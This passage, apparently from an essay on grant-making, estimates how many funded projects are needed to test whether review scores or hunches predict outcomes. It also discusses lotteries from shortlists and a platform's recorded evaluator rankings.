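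These are minimum figures, because the judges of the outcomes will disagree with each other too. If their ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21, and the funder will need about 170 projects instead of 85. To show that hunches predict outcomes better than the written case does, the funder will need about 190 projects if hunches correlate with outcomes at 0.3, scores for the written case at 0.1, and the two sets of scores with each other at 0.5.

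A funder that cares mainly about rare successes would need many more projects to test whether review scores predict them. If 5% of projects become great successes, and those in the better-scored half are twice as likely to do so as the others, detecting that difference would take about 1,300 projects.

How the funder draws its random grants also matters. To keep its favourites, it might fund the top 40 of 200 acceptable applications and draw 20 more at random from the other 160. Each project drawn would then represent eight applications, so a few unusual results among those 20 could change the estimate a lot. After weighting, the 60 projects would provide only about as much information as 30 drawn at random from all 200.

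Drawing all the grants at random from a shortlist would avoid this problem, and it may lower the quality of the funded projects only slightly. If the AI Security Institute had drawn its 60 projects at random from the shortlist of 101 instead of taking the 60 with the best scores, the average project would have been worse by about 0.65 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between scores and results. That is 0.07 standard deviations if r is 0.1, and 0.20 if r is 0.3. The loss is larger when the correlation is stronger, but the funder then needs far fewer projects to detect the correlation.

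Lightcone Commons already collects some of the data such a test would need. Its evaluators record their rankings before anyone knows the results, and the platform encourages but does not require them to explain those rankings in writing. In a few years, somebody could check whether the rankings with written explanations were more accurate. However, evaluators choose when to explain, and may do so mostly for the projects they know best. The platform could remove that problem by randomly choosing which rankings evaluators must justify.
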